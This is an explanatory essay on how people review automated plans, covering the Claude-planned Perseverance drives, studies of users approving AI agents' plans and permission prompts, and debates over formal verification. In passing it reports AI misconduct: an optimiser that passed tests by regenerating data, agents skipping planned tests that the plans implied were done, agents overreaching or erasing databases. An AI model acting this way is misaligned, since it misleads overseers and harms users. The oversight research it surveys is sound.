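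The scientists first assumed that the spacecraft could not make all three observations they wanted, but later simulations gave a 2 percent chance that it could. One scientist objected that people might have spent a month arguing over the wrong choice. Several wanted the detailed predictions sooner, and Castano and colleagues planned to provide them earlier. Although the chance was small, the scientists evidently preferred to know which conflicts were certain and which were only likely.

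When one of the scientists accepted an additional observation, the predicted chance of completing their own observation fell from almost 100 percent to 70 percent. The scientist felt that this compromised their observation, and the group discussed ways to avoid the risk, including not using the spacecraft's autonomy. The scientist understood the prediction but objected to the lower chance of completing an observation they cared about, and no explanation of the planner would have changed that.

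To test trust, the researchers made the camera reset during the simulated flyby, so that the spacecraft photographed only the less important of two features already in the plan. They report that participants generally completed their tasks, and describe the findings as broadly favourable, but give no measurement of trust before or after the reset. The study had only six participants, two of them insiders, and made no comparison with existing tools, so it is best read as a source of design problems. For instance, the autonomy engineer did almost all the analysis with the timeline, the resource plot and short error messages, and hardly used a diagram of how the tasks depended on each other.

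Vaquero, Rossi and colleagues (2022), in *A Knowledge Engineering Framework for Mission Operations of Increasingly Autonomous Spacecraft*, did not study tools that explain the planner's choices before a plan goes to the spacecraft, but list them as future work. They also warn that people may be unable to state formally what they want, which would limit any method that compares a plan with the user's model.

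### Separating trust from decisions

An explanation can make people trust a system more without helping them use it better. Boyer, Robinson and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment that can detect this, described in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human–Autonomy Teaming Task*, which appeared online in June 2026. They compare types of explanation in a simulator where conditions change as people work, and measure performance, workload, trust, situational awareness and preference separately. A mission choosing between displays would need all five measures, because operators may prefer an explanation that doesn't improve their performance.

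*Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) describes an experiment in which people worked with an AI that recommended trajectories. Participants' general readiness to trust people or technology had no detectable effect on whether they finally agreed with the AI. It also had no detectable effect on how much they trusted the AI afterwards, as in Playbook's trust experiment.

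The experiment also varied whether participants could interact with a trajectory's quality measures or only look at them. Those who interacted with them tended to find the work more demanding and frustrating, and felt less successful. They also reported slightly less trust in the AI's abilities, though this difference was not statistically significant. Closer inspection may have made them aware of weaknesses in the recommendations, or the extra work may have annoyed them, and trust ratings alone cannot show which.

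Explanations may matter more when the right answer is unclear. In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, participants diagnosed spacecraft faults with an AI's help and did much worse when the evidence was ambiguous. The most detailed explanations were particularly effective at improving their performance in those cases. Diagnosis differs from approving a plan because there is a fault to identify, but the result suggests that testing only easy plans could underestimate the value of an explanation.

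Much of the wider research on making software's reasoning visible doesn't involve approval. A systematic review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, found that participants responded to the software's proposals in only six (35 percent) of the studies it covered. In one of the six, they had to find violations of known constraints in drone mission plans. A verified plan has already passed checks for such violations, so its reviewer mainly needs to notice what the model gets wrong or leaves out. To test whether explanations help with that, researchers would have to include bad plans that pass every check and count how often people reject them.

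## The Mars drives planned by generative AI in December 2025

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove two routes planned mostly by Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. Unlike the planners in the earlier cases, Claude is a generative model. It produces text and code from patterns learned in training, which does not guarantee a valid result. Engineers at JPL therefore had to check each route, and they made minor changes before sending the commands to Mars.

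### Who planned what

Signals take about 20 minutes to reach Mars, so nobody can steer a rover from Earth in real time. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), human drivers have instead spent 28 years marking out routes with waypoints, fixed locations where the rover takes up new instructions. Waypoints are usually at most 100 metres apart. Astronomy's *How Mars rover drivers navigate the Red Planet* reports that drivers plan and simulate complex moves in a 3-D replica of the terrain built from the rover's camera images.

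Claude used orbital images and slope data to identify features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, then generated a continuous path with waypoints. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude joined ten-metre segments into a path, then reviewed and revised its waypoints.

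The rover covered 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second. *Roving on the Edge*, by Maimone, Verma and colleagues, gives the one-sol record as 412 metres, so these drives were long but not extreme. The second drive took two hours and 35 minutes, according to NASA's *Perseverance Rover’s View of Crater Rim Drive*. That is about 95 metres an hour, close to the rover's average of 93 when it steers around hazards by itself.

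JPL's article overstates the AI's role by describing it as creating a route "without the input of human route planners". NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI* shows that drivers planned the start of the 10 December route, using images from the rover. Between waypoints, the rover chose its exact path with AutoNav, its self-driving software, which photographs the ground, maps the hazards and steers around them. The onboard planner is a separate system that makes what *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) calls scheduling decisions.

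| Part of the work | Who or what did it | Main information used |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the 10 December route | Rover drivers | Images from the rover |
| Waypoints for the rest | Claude | Orbital images and slope data |
| Changes to Claude's route | Rover drivers | Included images from the rover |
| Exact path between waypoints | AutoNav | Images taken during the drive |

### From waypoints to approved commands

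Claude also wrote the commands for the drive in Rover Markup Language, a format JPL had developed for Spirit and Opportunity. This made another kind of error possible, because a command could be faulty even if the route was sensible.

The engineers then ran the commands through a simulation that the mission uses every day. Both accounts say it covered more than 500,000 variables, but they describe its purpose differently, and both descriptions may well be right. According to JPL, the engineers used a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, to make sure the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic writes that the simulation checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route.

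The number of variables indicates how much of the rover's behaviour the simulation covered, but not how many kinds of bad route it would catch. If the simulated ground is firmer than the real sand, every variable can stay within its limits in the simulation and the real rover can still get stuck. Spirit got stuck in sand in 2009 and was never freed.

Engineers also reviewed the routes. Neither account reports how long this took, how many people took part, or whether they reran the simulation after making changes. Neither mentions a fault that the simulation found, and the only correction either describes came from people looking at pictures.

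### The sand ripples beside the route

At one point, Claude's route passed through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side. Anthropic reports that ground-level images, which Claude had not received, showed the ripples more clearly, so the drivers split the route more precisely there. Anthropic gives this as an example of the "minor changes" the engineers made and doesn't list the others.

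JPL's article doesn't mention any changes. It also says that the AI used the same imagery and data as human planners, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's example. JPL may have meant only the orbital data that people use to plan beyond the rover's view.

Orbital images can easily miss such detail. An orbital map the team sent to Perseverance that month for a different purpose had pixels half a metre wide.

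The drivers evidently understood the route and knew a fact about the ground that Claude did not, so the edit can be explained without opacity or distrust. MAPGEN's full command, by contrast, lacked the operators' preferences. Giving Claude the ground-level images might have prevented this edit. But such images exist only for terrain near places the rover has already been, so on a long drive both people and software have to rely on orbital images for part of the way.

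### Why a route is easier to review than a schedule

A reviewer can see a whole route on one map. NASA's published map shows Claude's planned path in magenta and the path the rover took in orange. A line through a boulder field looks wrong to an experienced driver, whatever software drew it. A timeline also presents a plan visually, but it doesn't show why the drive starts at 12:00 or how much heating and battery charge depend on that start time.

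Drivers can also compare the line with the one they would have drawn. This works much like a contrastive explanation, except that the expert supplies the alternative and nobody has to rerun the planner. Where the two lines differ, there is a particular rock, slope or patch of sand to examine. Comparing schedules is less informative, because two schedules can differ in a dozen start times without any difference showing the reason for it.

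Changes to a route also tend to have local effects. Suppose three waypoints lie in a straight line, 30 metres apart, and a driver moves the middle one five metres sideways. The route becomes less than a metre longer, which adds about half a minute at the rover's usual speed, and the other waypoints stay where they are. In the earlier example of a rover's day, by contrast, delaying imaging by 20 minutes also delayed the drive by 20 minutes, and a later drive can miss an orbiter's pass or overlap with the arm activity. Someone reviewing a schedule has to trace these effects through the rest of the day.

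A map can also limit what the rover decides for itself. On NASA's map, AutoNav may only pick paths inside "keep-in zones". A driver who is satisfied with all the ground in a zone doesn't need to predict the exact path. The time windows in Perseverance's daily plans have a similar purpose but allow too many schedules for the team to check each one. NASA doesn't specify who drew the zones for this drive. Maimone and colleagues describe human drivers setting keep-out zones, the opposite kind, before a drive.

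Engineers could therefore judge Claude's route without knowing how Claude arrived at it, as operators on Mars Express could check a data plan without following the calculation behind it. The mission's Caspian tool explains the rover's own steering choices but not Claude's waypoints. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* describes how Caspian displays the paths that the rover's AutoNav system considered and why AutoNav chose one of them.

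But rover drivers may not inspect a route closely enough if they did not draw it themselves, even when it is easy to inspect. In an experiment by Layton and colleagues, some pilots overlooked a storm near the finished route that software had given them.

### Risks that a map does not show

In autumn 2024, Perseverance began to climb Summerland Trail, a slope of 15 to 20 degrees. Maimone and colleagues recall that the team had expected an easy climb, because the slope was moderate and the surface resembled ground that rovers had crossed before. But the soil was so loose that the wheels slipped and many drives stopped with faults. Drivers eventually got the rover up by moving it to the northern side of the hill, where rocks showed through the soil.

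If Claude had proposed the original route, the drivers would probably have agreed with it. Comparing a generated route with an expert's can only reveal problems the expert would recognise. AutoNav might not have helped either, since *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) notes that planning from the shape of the ground does not fully capture risks such as slipping.

Routes also become harder to review when time matters more. In *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty*, Ho, Adang and colleagues (2026) simulated a rover near the Moon's pole, based on NASA's VIPER mission. The rover has about 24 hours to drill at three sites, explore the ground between them and reach an exit point. Drilling alone takes 16.5 hours. Glare from the low Sun interferes with the cameras, so the rover's speed depends on its direction and the time of day. It also has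 to avoid shadows and places where it would lose communication.

In one example from Ho and colleagues, the planner's route took 20.15 hours before detours for exploration were added. When they forced the rover to visit the sites in a worse order, the total rose to 24.45 hours, which exceeded the limit. This would not be obvious from the line on the map. They think verifying such a route by hand is likely to be impractical, because the route is also a schedule.

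In another study, a conventional planner chose the route, and a language model answered questions about it instead of planning the route as Claude did. The model could rerun the planner if the user wanted to try an alternative. With access to the planner and the mission's documents, 90.9 percent of the model's responses were faithful to the planner's output, as judged by a second model, compared with 26.7 percent when it answered unaided. When the two models swapped roles, the figure with the same access was only 65.3 percent. These scores don't measure whether scientists who read the answers would catch a bad route.

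### How much the engineers' acceptance proves

The December drives are good evidence that experienced engineers do not reject plans simply because a generative model made them. Their edit also had a specific technical reason. But the engineers who reviewed the routes were working on the demonstration, so they had an interest in its success. Drivers on an ordinary shift, given a route they had not asked for, might have been less willing to accept it.

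Both organisations also had reasons to publicise a success. JPL presented the work to leaders from the space and AI industries when it opened its Rover Operations Center that month, and Anthropic sells the model. Neither reports how many routes Claude generated before the team had two it was willing to send, or how the team picked the terrain. A sensible choice would have been terrain where a poor route was unlikely to do much harm.

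Two successful drives are weak evidence of how often such routes would fail. Even if 30 percent of them failed, two in a row would succeed about half the time. The two drives made up about 1 percent of the distance Perseverance had covered by then. AutoNav may also have steered around obstacles that Claude's route did not avoid, so the rover's safe arrival is evidence about the whole system more than about the waypoints.

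The engineers estimate that using Claude will halve route-planning time, but Anthropic does not explain whether this includes the time people spend reviewing the route. Comparing every leg with ground-level images could use up much of the time saved, but a driver who only glances at the map might miss the ripples.

A stronger test would give drivers unlabeled routes, some planned by colleagues and others by Claude. Some of the routes would contain a hazard visible only in the rover's own images. The drivers' edits and rejections would show whether they held both sources to the same standard and how often they caught the planted hazards.

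### Use since the demonstration

The robotic operations team has good reason to want faster planning. Maimone and colleagues report that 25 people left the team between September 2024 and December 2025, and that budget cuts allowed it to replace only 40 percent of them. Their paper covers the period of both AI-planned drives but does not discuss the drives.

There is little sign that AI route planning became routine in 2026. In August, Loupia (2026), in *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars*, still described it as a tool that NASA was testing. In October, JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) credited AutoNav with plotting the course between "waypoints selected by rover planners on Earth". The rover had by then driven almost three kilometres since the demonstration. Neither article reports further AI-planned drives, measured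 time savings, or routes that drivers rejected or heavily edited.

The lack of reported use is weak evidence that drivers disliked the later routes, because an understaffed team may want a planning aid but lack the time to test it. In the same period, staff shortages were delaying tests of new features in Perseverance's own driving software, and the mission kept those features off until the tests were complete.

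## Studies of people approving AI agents' plans

Engineers ran Claude's routes through a simulator and compared them with pictures of the ground before sending them to Mars. People who use AI agents usually have less evidence for judging a plan. An agent is a program that uses a language model to choose steps towards a goal and carries them out with tools, for example by editing files, sending email or paying a bill. Many agents first write a plan and ask the user to approve it, but the user sees only plausible text that no constraint checker has tested.

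### What approval permits

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have a "plan mode". *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) describes how it works. The developer asks for a change to a program. The agent reads the relevant files, runs commands to trace how data moves between them, and writes a plan that lists the files it will change and describes the changes. The developer can question the plan, ask for a revision or, in some tools, edit the text. Once the developer accepts the plan, the agent starts changing the program.

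In one test task, the agent had to add a trash folder to a bookmark manager. A plan might specify that deleting a bookmark only marks it, that searches skip marked bookmarks, and that the program erases them after 30 days. A developer can understand every sentence and still not know whether some other screen displays deleted bookmarks, because a plan that omits that screen looks as complete as one that includes it.

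Such a plan is not verified the way a rover's plan is, because there is no model of actions and constraints to check it against. Programs have tests, but these run on the finished code. The agent also treats the plan as a long instruction and may depart from it. Felder and colleagues cite a study by Liu and others of 16,991 runs, in which coding agents often deviated from their plans and did worse with a poor plan than with none.

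Users may also have to approve individual actions while the agent works. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code by default asked for permission before it ran a command or modified a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company began changing this default in August 2026. In auto mode, a separate classifier allows most actions and blocks those it rates as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. When asked for approval, people judge a single command differently from a plan.

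### Trust in flawed plans

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (*Plan-Then-Execute*, 2025) tested whether people notice when an agent's plan is wrong. They gave 248 crowd workers six everyday tasks and an assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo, a much weaker model than today's. The assistant wrote a numbered plan for each task, then turned each main step into one action in a simulated bank, airline or repair service. Three of the six plans were flawed.

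About half of the participants could edit the plans. The other 127 had to take them as they were, and were asked whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. Converted from the published scores, their answers were:

| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Correct result with no user involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 84% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card | Flawed | 84% | 78% |
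| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 94% | 44% |
| Change an alarm | Sound | 96% | 95% |
| Book flights | Sound | 85% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

On average, 87 percent of people trusted the flawed plans and the same share trusted the sound ones, so a person's trust in a plan was almost no indication of its quality. He and colleagues suggest that the flawed plans misled people because they were clearly structured and covered most of what the task required.

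The flaw in the currency plan was hard to see. One step contained two transactions, but the assistant could carry out only one action per step, so it skipped one of them. The tutorial had taught participants this rule, but the step read like normal English. To catch the error, a reviewer had to work out how the assistant would turn the sentence into an action.

A plan's quality did not always determine whether trusting it was a mistake. The credit card plan was flawed but usually worked. The plan for the trip to Japan was sound, but the task nearly always went wrong because the assistant then chose an itinerary that didn't match the request.

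Editing helped less than the researchers had expected. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. Their changes raised the success rate for currency exchange from zero to just over 10 percent, but made the three plans that were already sound worse on average. Editing did not make people's trust more accurate. For the trip, letting people check each action as it came up helped more, raising the success rate from 6 to 23 percent among those who couldn't edit the plan.

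Nobody's money was at risk in the simulation. The 127 people in the table also could not refuse a plan, so their answers measure belief rather than approval.

### Approval rates at Atlassian and Anthropic

*Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (2024) describes HULA, a coding agent that engineers at the software company Atlassian used for real work. An engineer had to approve HULA's plan before it wrote code. HULA produced plans for 527 of 663 work items, and engineers approved 433 of those plans, or 82 percent. The plans were probably not polished. In a separate test on Atlassian's past issues, the planner found an average of 30 percent of the correct items.

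Atlassian's *Introducing HULA* reports that HULA generated code for 87 percent of the approved plans. About a quarter of that work reached a pull request, a formal proposal to add code to the shared program, and engineers merged 59 percent of those. Only about one approved plan in eight therefore led to merged code. This makes the 82 percent approval rate less worrying, because approving a plan meant little more than agreeing to try it, and an engineer who approved a doubtful plan could still discard the result.

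In Anthropic's figures for Claude Code, users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of plans, so their response depends heavily on what they are asked to approve. Anthropic doesn't define a rejection, which may include sending a plan back for changes. Even so, the rejection rate is too high for users to be approving plans automatically.

Most commands are probably harmless, so the 97 percent doesn't prove carelessness either. To find out whether people notice the dangerous ones, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89 percent of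 the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to support a change to its product, and the testers were working in a test environment where they had little to lose. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomly assigned the number of prompts testers saw before the dangerous one. If it didn't, the testers who had reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest. But a catch rate of 13.6 percent is so low that the testers can't have been reading most prompts with any care.

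### The plan as a stand-in for the work

Some experienced developers judge an agent's work by its plan, which gives them a reason to take plans more seriously than permission prompts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025. They found that participants treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its actual work, citing five of them. One participant objected to anything they disliked in the plan and said of the rest, "I don't care what it does in between."

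Few of the 17 participants watched the agent as it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues think this was partly because the participants broke large jobs into small ones, which an agent finished quickly and which were easier to test afterwards. Twelve of the participants worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and all 17 used agents regularly, so other people may watch their agents more or less often.

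Before building their own planning tool, Felder and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners, nine of them at large software companies. Six described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them, or simply approving them. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the change or expected to inspect the result. One spent less than five minutes on a plan and then read the code line by line, while another barely reviewed the code after reading the plan.

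Reviewing either the plan or the code can work if the developer reads that one carefully. It is riskier to skim the plan because the code will be reviewed later, and then skim the code because it matches the plan.

Like the rover operators, some practitioners had run into problems with knowledge missing from the model. One described a plan that relied on a connection the company's network did not allow. The restriction was documented deep in another team's wiki, where the agent had not looked. Another pointed out that some constraints exist only "in someone's head". A reviewer who knows of such a constraint has good reason to reject a plan that violates it, but a reviewer new to the code is no more likely than the agent to notice the problem.

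### Rules that people write in advance

If people stop reading prompts, one remedy is to let them decide beforehand what an agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and the other seven went beyond them (overreach), such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

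One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a model allowed eight actions and referred ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group first wrote rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approve every action | Model decides what to refer | User writes rules |
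|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The participants who wrote rules blocked the least. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day, and they usually approved. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, they had approved 133 when asked.

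Rule writers approved 67 percent of the prompts for overreach they saw, compared with 40 percent in the group that decided everything case by case. Some of this gap arises because the count leaves out actions the rules blocked automatically. A person who chose "never" for private data would probably have refused those prompts. But the rules blocked only 31 actions, and even with those included, 60 percent of the overreach went ahead. The gap Yan describes between having a preference and committing to it explains why so many decisions came back to people, but not why they were then more willing to approve. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk.

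The result is less certain because Yan added some rule writers after random assignment had ended, to even out the groups, and because only the difference from the first group, not the second, remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Overreach was also sometimes welcome. All 31 rule writers who received the prompt let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, and many people would be glad of that help. This less easily explains why 74 percent of the rule writers who were asked let the agent read their private messages, compared with only 35 percent in the first group.

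### Making reviewers look at assumptions

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried to change how people read a plan. They had 214 people use an AI tool for writing tasks, such as analysing a set of product reviews. The tool produced a plan and a draft. Before they could review the draft, one group had to answer short questions about what the plan took for granted. A second group had to answer questions about how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group answered both sets, and a control group answered neither.

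The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and did not increase mental effort. Using both sets of questions together brought no further benefit and may have done harm. However, users thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so a company that chose between the two sets by asking its users would probably pick the less effective one.

"What if" questions resemble the contrastive explanations described earlier, but these participants had to imagine the alternative instead of seeing it, so the finding is only weak evidence against contrastive explanation. Participants were also judging a draft the tool had already finished, and no agent would act on their answer.

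Felder and colleagues built a tool, Waypoint, that lists the agent's assumptions in the plan. Each assumption has a label showing whether the agent found it in the code, took it from an outside source, will test it later, or has no evidence for it. The plan also lists important decisions with the alternatives the agent rejected, and ends each phase with criteria for success. Developers can comment on any part, reject an assumption, or add a criterion.

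Sixteen developers each planned one new feature with Waypoint and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. Agents then implemented all 32 plans without further help, and the researchers traced what happened to the developers' requests.

| | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for review and revision | 8.2 min | 18.0 min |
| Requests for tests, criteria or evidence | 6 | 20 |
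| Requests about what the software should do | 7 | 15 |
| Requests about the plan's presentation or the agent's process | 20 | 9 |
| Accepted requests that the agent carried out | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |

With Waypoint, developers spent less of their effort making the plan readable and more on what the software should do and how to check it. They also felt more in control, trusted the tool more, and were more willing to let the agent proceed. But they did no better on a three-question quiz about the code and the plan, so their greater confidence could be over-reliance. The study can't show whether it was, because the researchers did not plant any errors for reviewers to find, and such a short quiz with 16 people could miss a real improvement in understanding.

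The last row of the table shows how reliable a plan is as a record of the work. In ordinary plan mode, agents failed to carry out 7 of the 18 requests, although all 18 were in the accepted plans. Six of the seven concerned planned tests, a final check, or delivery in stages. A developer who relied on the plan would have assumed these steps had been done.

Waypoint's better record is probably due in part to its instructions, which required the agent to attach evidence to each criterion it marked complete. The requests also differed between the two conditions, so the proportions aren't strictly comparable. Review took longer with Waypoint, and so did building a feature, which took 21.7 minutes on average instead of 15.0 and cost $4.15 instead of $3.29.

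### Does approving wear people down?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that better prompts will not be enough if overseeing agents weakens people's ability to oversee them. Users have to pursue their own goal while supervising a program that produces text faster than anyone can read it. Because most requests are harmless, users start judging them quickly and out of habit, and find it hard to switch back to careful thought for the rare request that needs it. Over time, they also do less of the underlying work themselves and lose the skill they would need to spot a mistake. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983.

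Mitchell and colleagues add that careless approvals could also make the agents worse. Developers commonly train language models on people's responses, so these approvals could reinforce behaviour that a careful reviewer would have stopped.

The evidence is strongest for the first part of this argument. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as the prompts piled up, as you would expect from fatigue within a single session. Over longer periods, Felder and colleagues cite research in which people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code approved more of it and wrote fewer comments. Fatigue could explain this, but the reviewers could also have learned that the code was usually good. The claim about lost skills rests mostly on evidence from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, though it fits the rover team's choice to assign shifts by hand to keep a feel for staffing.

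People who accept that fatigue is real still disagree about what to do. Mitchell and colleagues want companies to add deliberate pauses, rotate reviewers and help them keep their skills. Anthropic instead took most of the decisions away from users, arguing that its classifier catches more. These proposals are compatible, since a person who sees five prompts a day can give each more attention than one who sees a hundred. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

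### Why rover planners held back

Claude Code's users approve nearly every command when prompted for permission, whereas the rover teams using MAPGEN rarely asked for a complete automatic plan. The difference is smaller for whole plans, many of which Claude Code's users reject.

The best-documented differences are in the number of decisions and the time spent on them. Spirit's team took about 18 hours to prepare one sol's commands. Yan's participants spent an average of about eight seconds on each action when they had to approve all 18. Anthropic estimates that developers are prompted to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. Its experiment is the only one of these studies to link the number of earlier prompts to the errors people miss. The number of prompts is therefore the best-supported reason why people approve commands easily, though it can't explain why He's participants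 trusted flawed plans when they had only six to consider.

The evidence on accountability comes only from interviews, but it is suggestive. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues read and approved every line of an agent's code because colleagues made decisions in meetings that relied on a full understanding of it. MAPGEN's operators had a similar reason to want a plan they could explain at the approval meeting. Another developer was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration. A prototype also does less damage if it fails, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of accountability from that of the consequences of error. Researchers could separate them by giving a group of developers the same task and telling half of them that they would have to present the plan to colleagues.

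Several practitioners said they accepted plans they hadn't fully understood because mistakes would do little harm. In He and colleagues' experiment, people who saw more risk in a task tended to trust its plan less (a correlation of −0.29). But the three flawed plans were all for the tasks that people in a pilot study had rated riskiest, and most participants trusted them anyway. Developers may also overestimate how much they can undo; Dhanorkar and colleagues mention a coding agent that erased databases.

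The effect of expertise is harder to assess because none of these studies gave experts and novices the same faulty plan. Rover planners knew their spacecraft well, whereas He and Yan tested members of the public and Waypoint's reviewers had never seen the program before. One experienced developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that with an unfamiliar software library, "I usually will have to trust the model". But knowledge doesn't help someone who has stopped reading, and Anthropic's testers were professionals.

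Whether people approve a plan may depend as much on its form as on who reviews it. MAPGEN's complete schedules lacked an intuitive structure, so an operator could tell at once that they would be difficult to explain. An agent's plan has headings, numbered steps and reasons, and a reviewer can follow all of it without noticing what is missing. Rejecting an agent's plan also means more work, because the developer may have to write the code, while a MAPGEN operator could use the same software to build much the same plan in pieces. To test whether fluent text makes reviewers less critical, researchers could give one group a faulty plan as a bare timetable and another group the same plan as a well-written document, then count how many in each group reject it.

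## Whether a verified plan also has to be understood

Studies of AI agents suggest that people often trust a faulty plan even when they can follow every sentence. One response is to rely less on people's judgment and more on automatic checks. Some AI safety researchers argue that with strong enough checks, nobody needs to understand how a system reached its answer.

### The case for trusting the check

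*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's output affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a guarantee, ideally a proof, that the output meets the specification according to the model. For a rover's plan, the world model would include how much time and energy a drive takes, and the specification would include the flight rules. If the plan passes, the guarantee holds even if nobody can follow how the system made it.

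Discovering a proof may take a powerful AI system, but a program of a few hundred lines can check it. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore argue that people need to understand only that program, not the proof. People still have to trust the world model, so it should ideally be readable. A readable world model may be easier to achieve than a readable plan, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a strategy for winning. On a rover, a rule against driving while the arm moves takes one line to write, but a schedule that satisfies hundreds of such rules may have no structure that a person can follow.

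Human review is also a weak alternative, as the experiments with agents' plans and pilots' routes showed. Requiring plans to match what people expect can make them less efficient, as it did for Chakraborti's robot in the damaged building.

Software provides some evidence that stronger checks help. *SWE-Proof* (2026) found that a stricter audit overturned 26.8 percent of AI-written fixes for real bugs that had passed every test. When agents were given a formal specification and had to prove that their code met it, a verifier's check against the reference specification lowered the success rate by only 0.9 percentage points. However, the experiment treated that reference as correct by definition, so it could not reveal anything the reference left out.

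### What a proof does not cover

Perseverance's landing illustrates the main objection. Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* explains that engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs would not cause the landing software to fail. The guarantee did not cover a defective transistor or the physical descent to Mars. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 percent of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave most of the risk. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the three-part design only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world.

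Supporters answer that a model can be accurate without being exact. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends models that give a range wide enough to include what will happen. If the model in the earlier soft-sand example had allowed for a drive of up to 150 minutes, the verifier would have accepted only plans that still worked if the drive took that long. Such wide ranges waste capacity, as Perseverance's team knows from its cautious energy predictions.

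Dalrymple and colleagues also give a simple way to discount a proof when the model may be wrong. Suppose that the chance of an error in the model is at most ε at each of n steps. A plan that is safe in the model will then be safe in the world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>

A 20-step plan with an independent 1 percent chance of error at each step has about an 82 percent chance of finishing without an error. But a proof cannot supply the error rate, which people have to estimate from experience with the real system. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a written model at least makes them explicit. Human reviewers also rely on assumptions, since they compare a plan with a mental model that nobody else can inspect.

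A broad world model does not help if the specification omits something people want. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI optimiser that had to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves data and returns it on request. The new version was about six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it did not save the data. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so the program regenerated them instead. The requirements did not state that the program had to store whatever its users supplied, and Krentsel and colleagues admit they had not thought to include this.

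They believe a human expert would probably have rejected the program, though they did not test this. They also warn that extra reviewers who work from the same requirements and tests can share blind spots. Understanding a plan therefore helps most when the reviewer also knows something missing from the model, as the camera engineer did when he or she knew the morning would be cold.

### A rover in a dune

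The best-known Mars drive to fail for lack of a safety check took place on 26 April 2005. According to JPL's *Opportunity's Sol 446 Position, with Relative Heights*, the rover had covered nearly 40 metres of a planned 90-metre drive when its wheels began to slip in a sand ripple about a third of a metre tall. The wheels kept turning long enough to cover the remaining 50 metres, but the rover barely moved. It stopped only when it detected that a turn at the end of the drive had gone wrong. JPL's *Looking Back at 'Purgatory Dune'* (2005) reports that freeing it took more than five weeks.

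The missing constraint was a limit on slip, the share of the wheels' turning that does not move the rover forward:

slip = 1 − (distance travelled ÷ distance the wheels turned)

A driver named Maxwell told SpaceRef that the team afterwards had the rover stop about every five metres to check for slip. In October 2005, the slip limit was 40 percent. On a planned 45-metre drive that month, the rover measured 44.5 percent slip after the first five-metre segment and stopped. With the same rule in April, the wheels would have turned for about five metres in the ripple instead of 50.

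This is an imperfect example of a verified plan that failed, because the published accounts do not list the checks that the April plan had passed. The rover's software also had relevant safeguards already. In *A Mars Rover's Great Escape*, the mission's lead scientist, Steve Squyres, says that the team would start "turning back on" many of the driving software's safety checks. The team therefore probably knew about the constraint, although it was missing from that day's drive.

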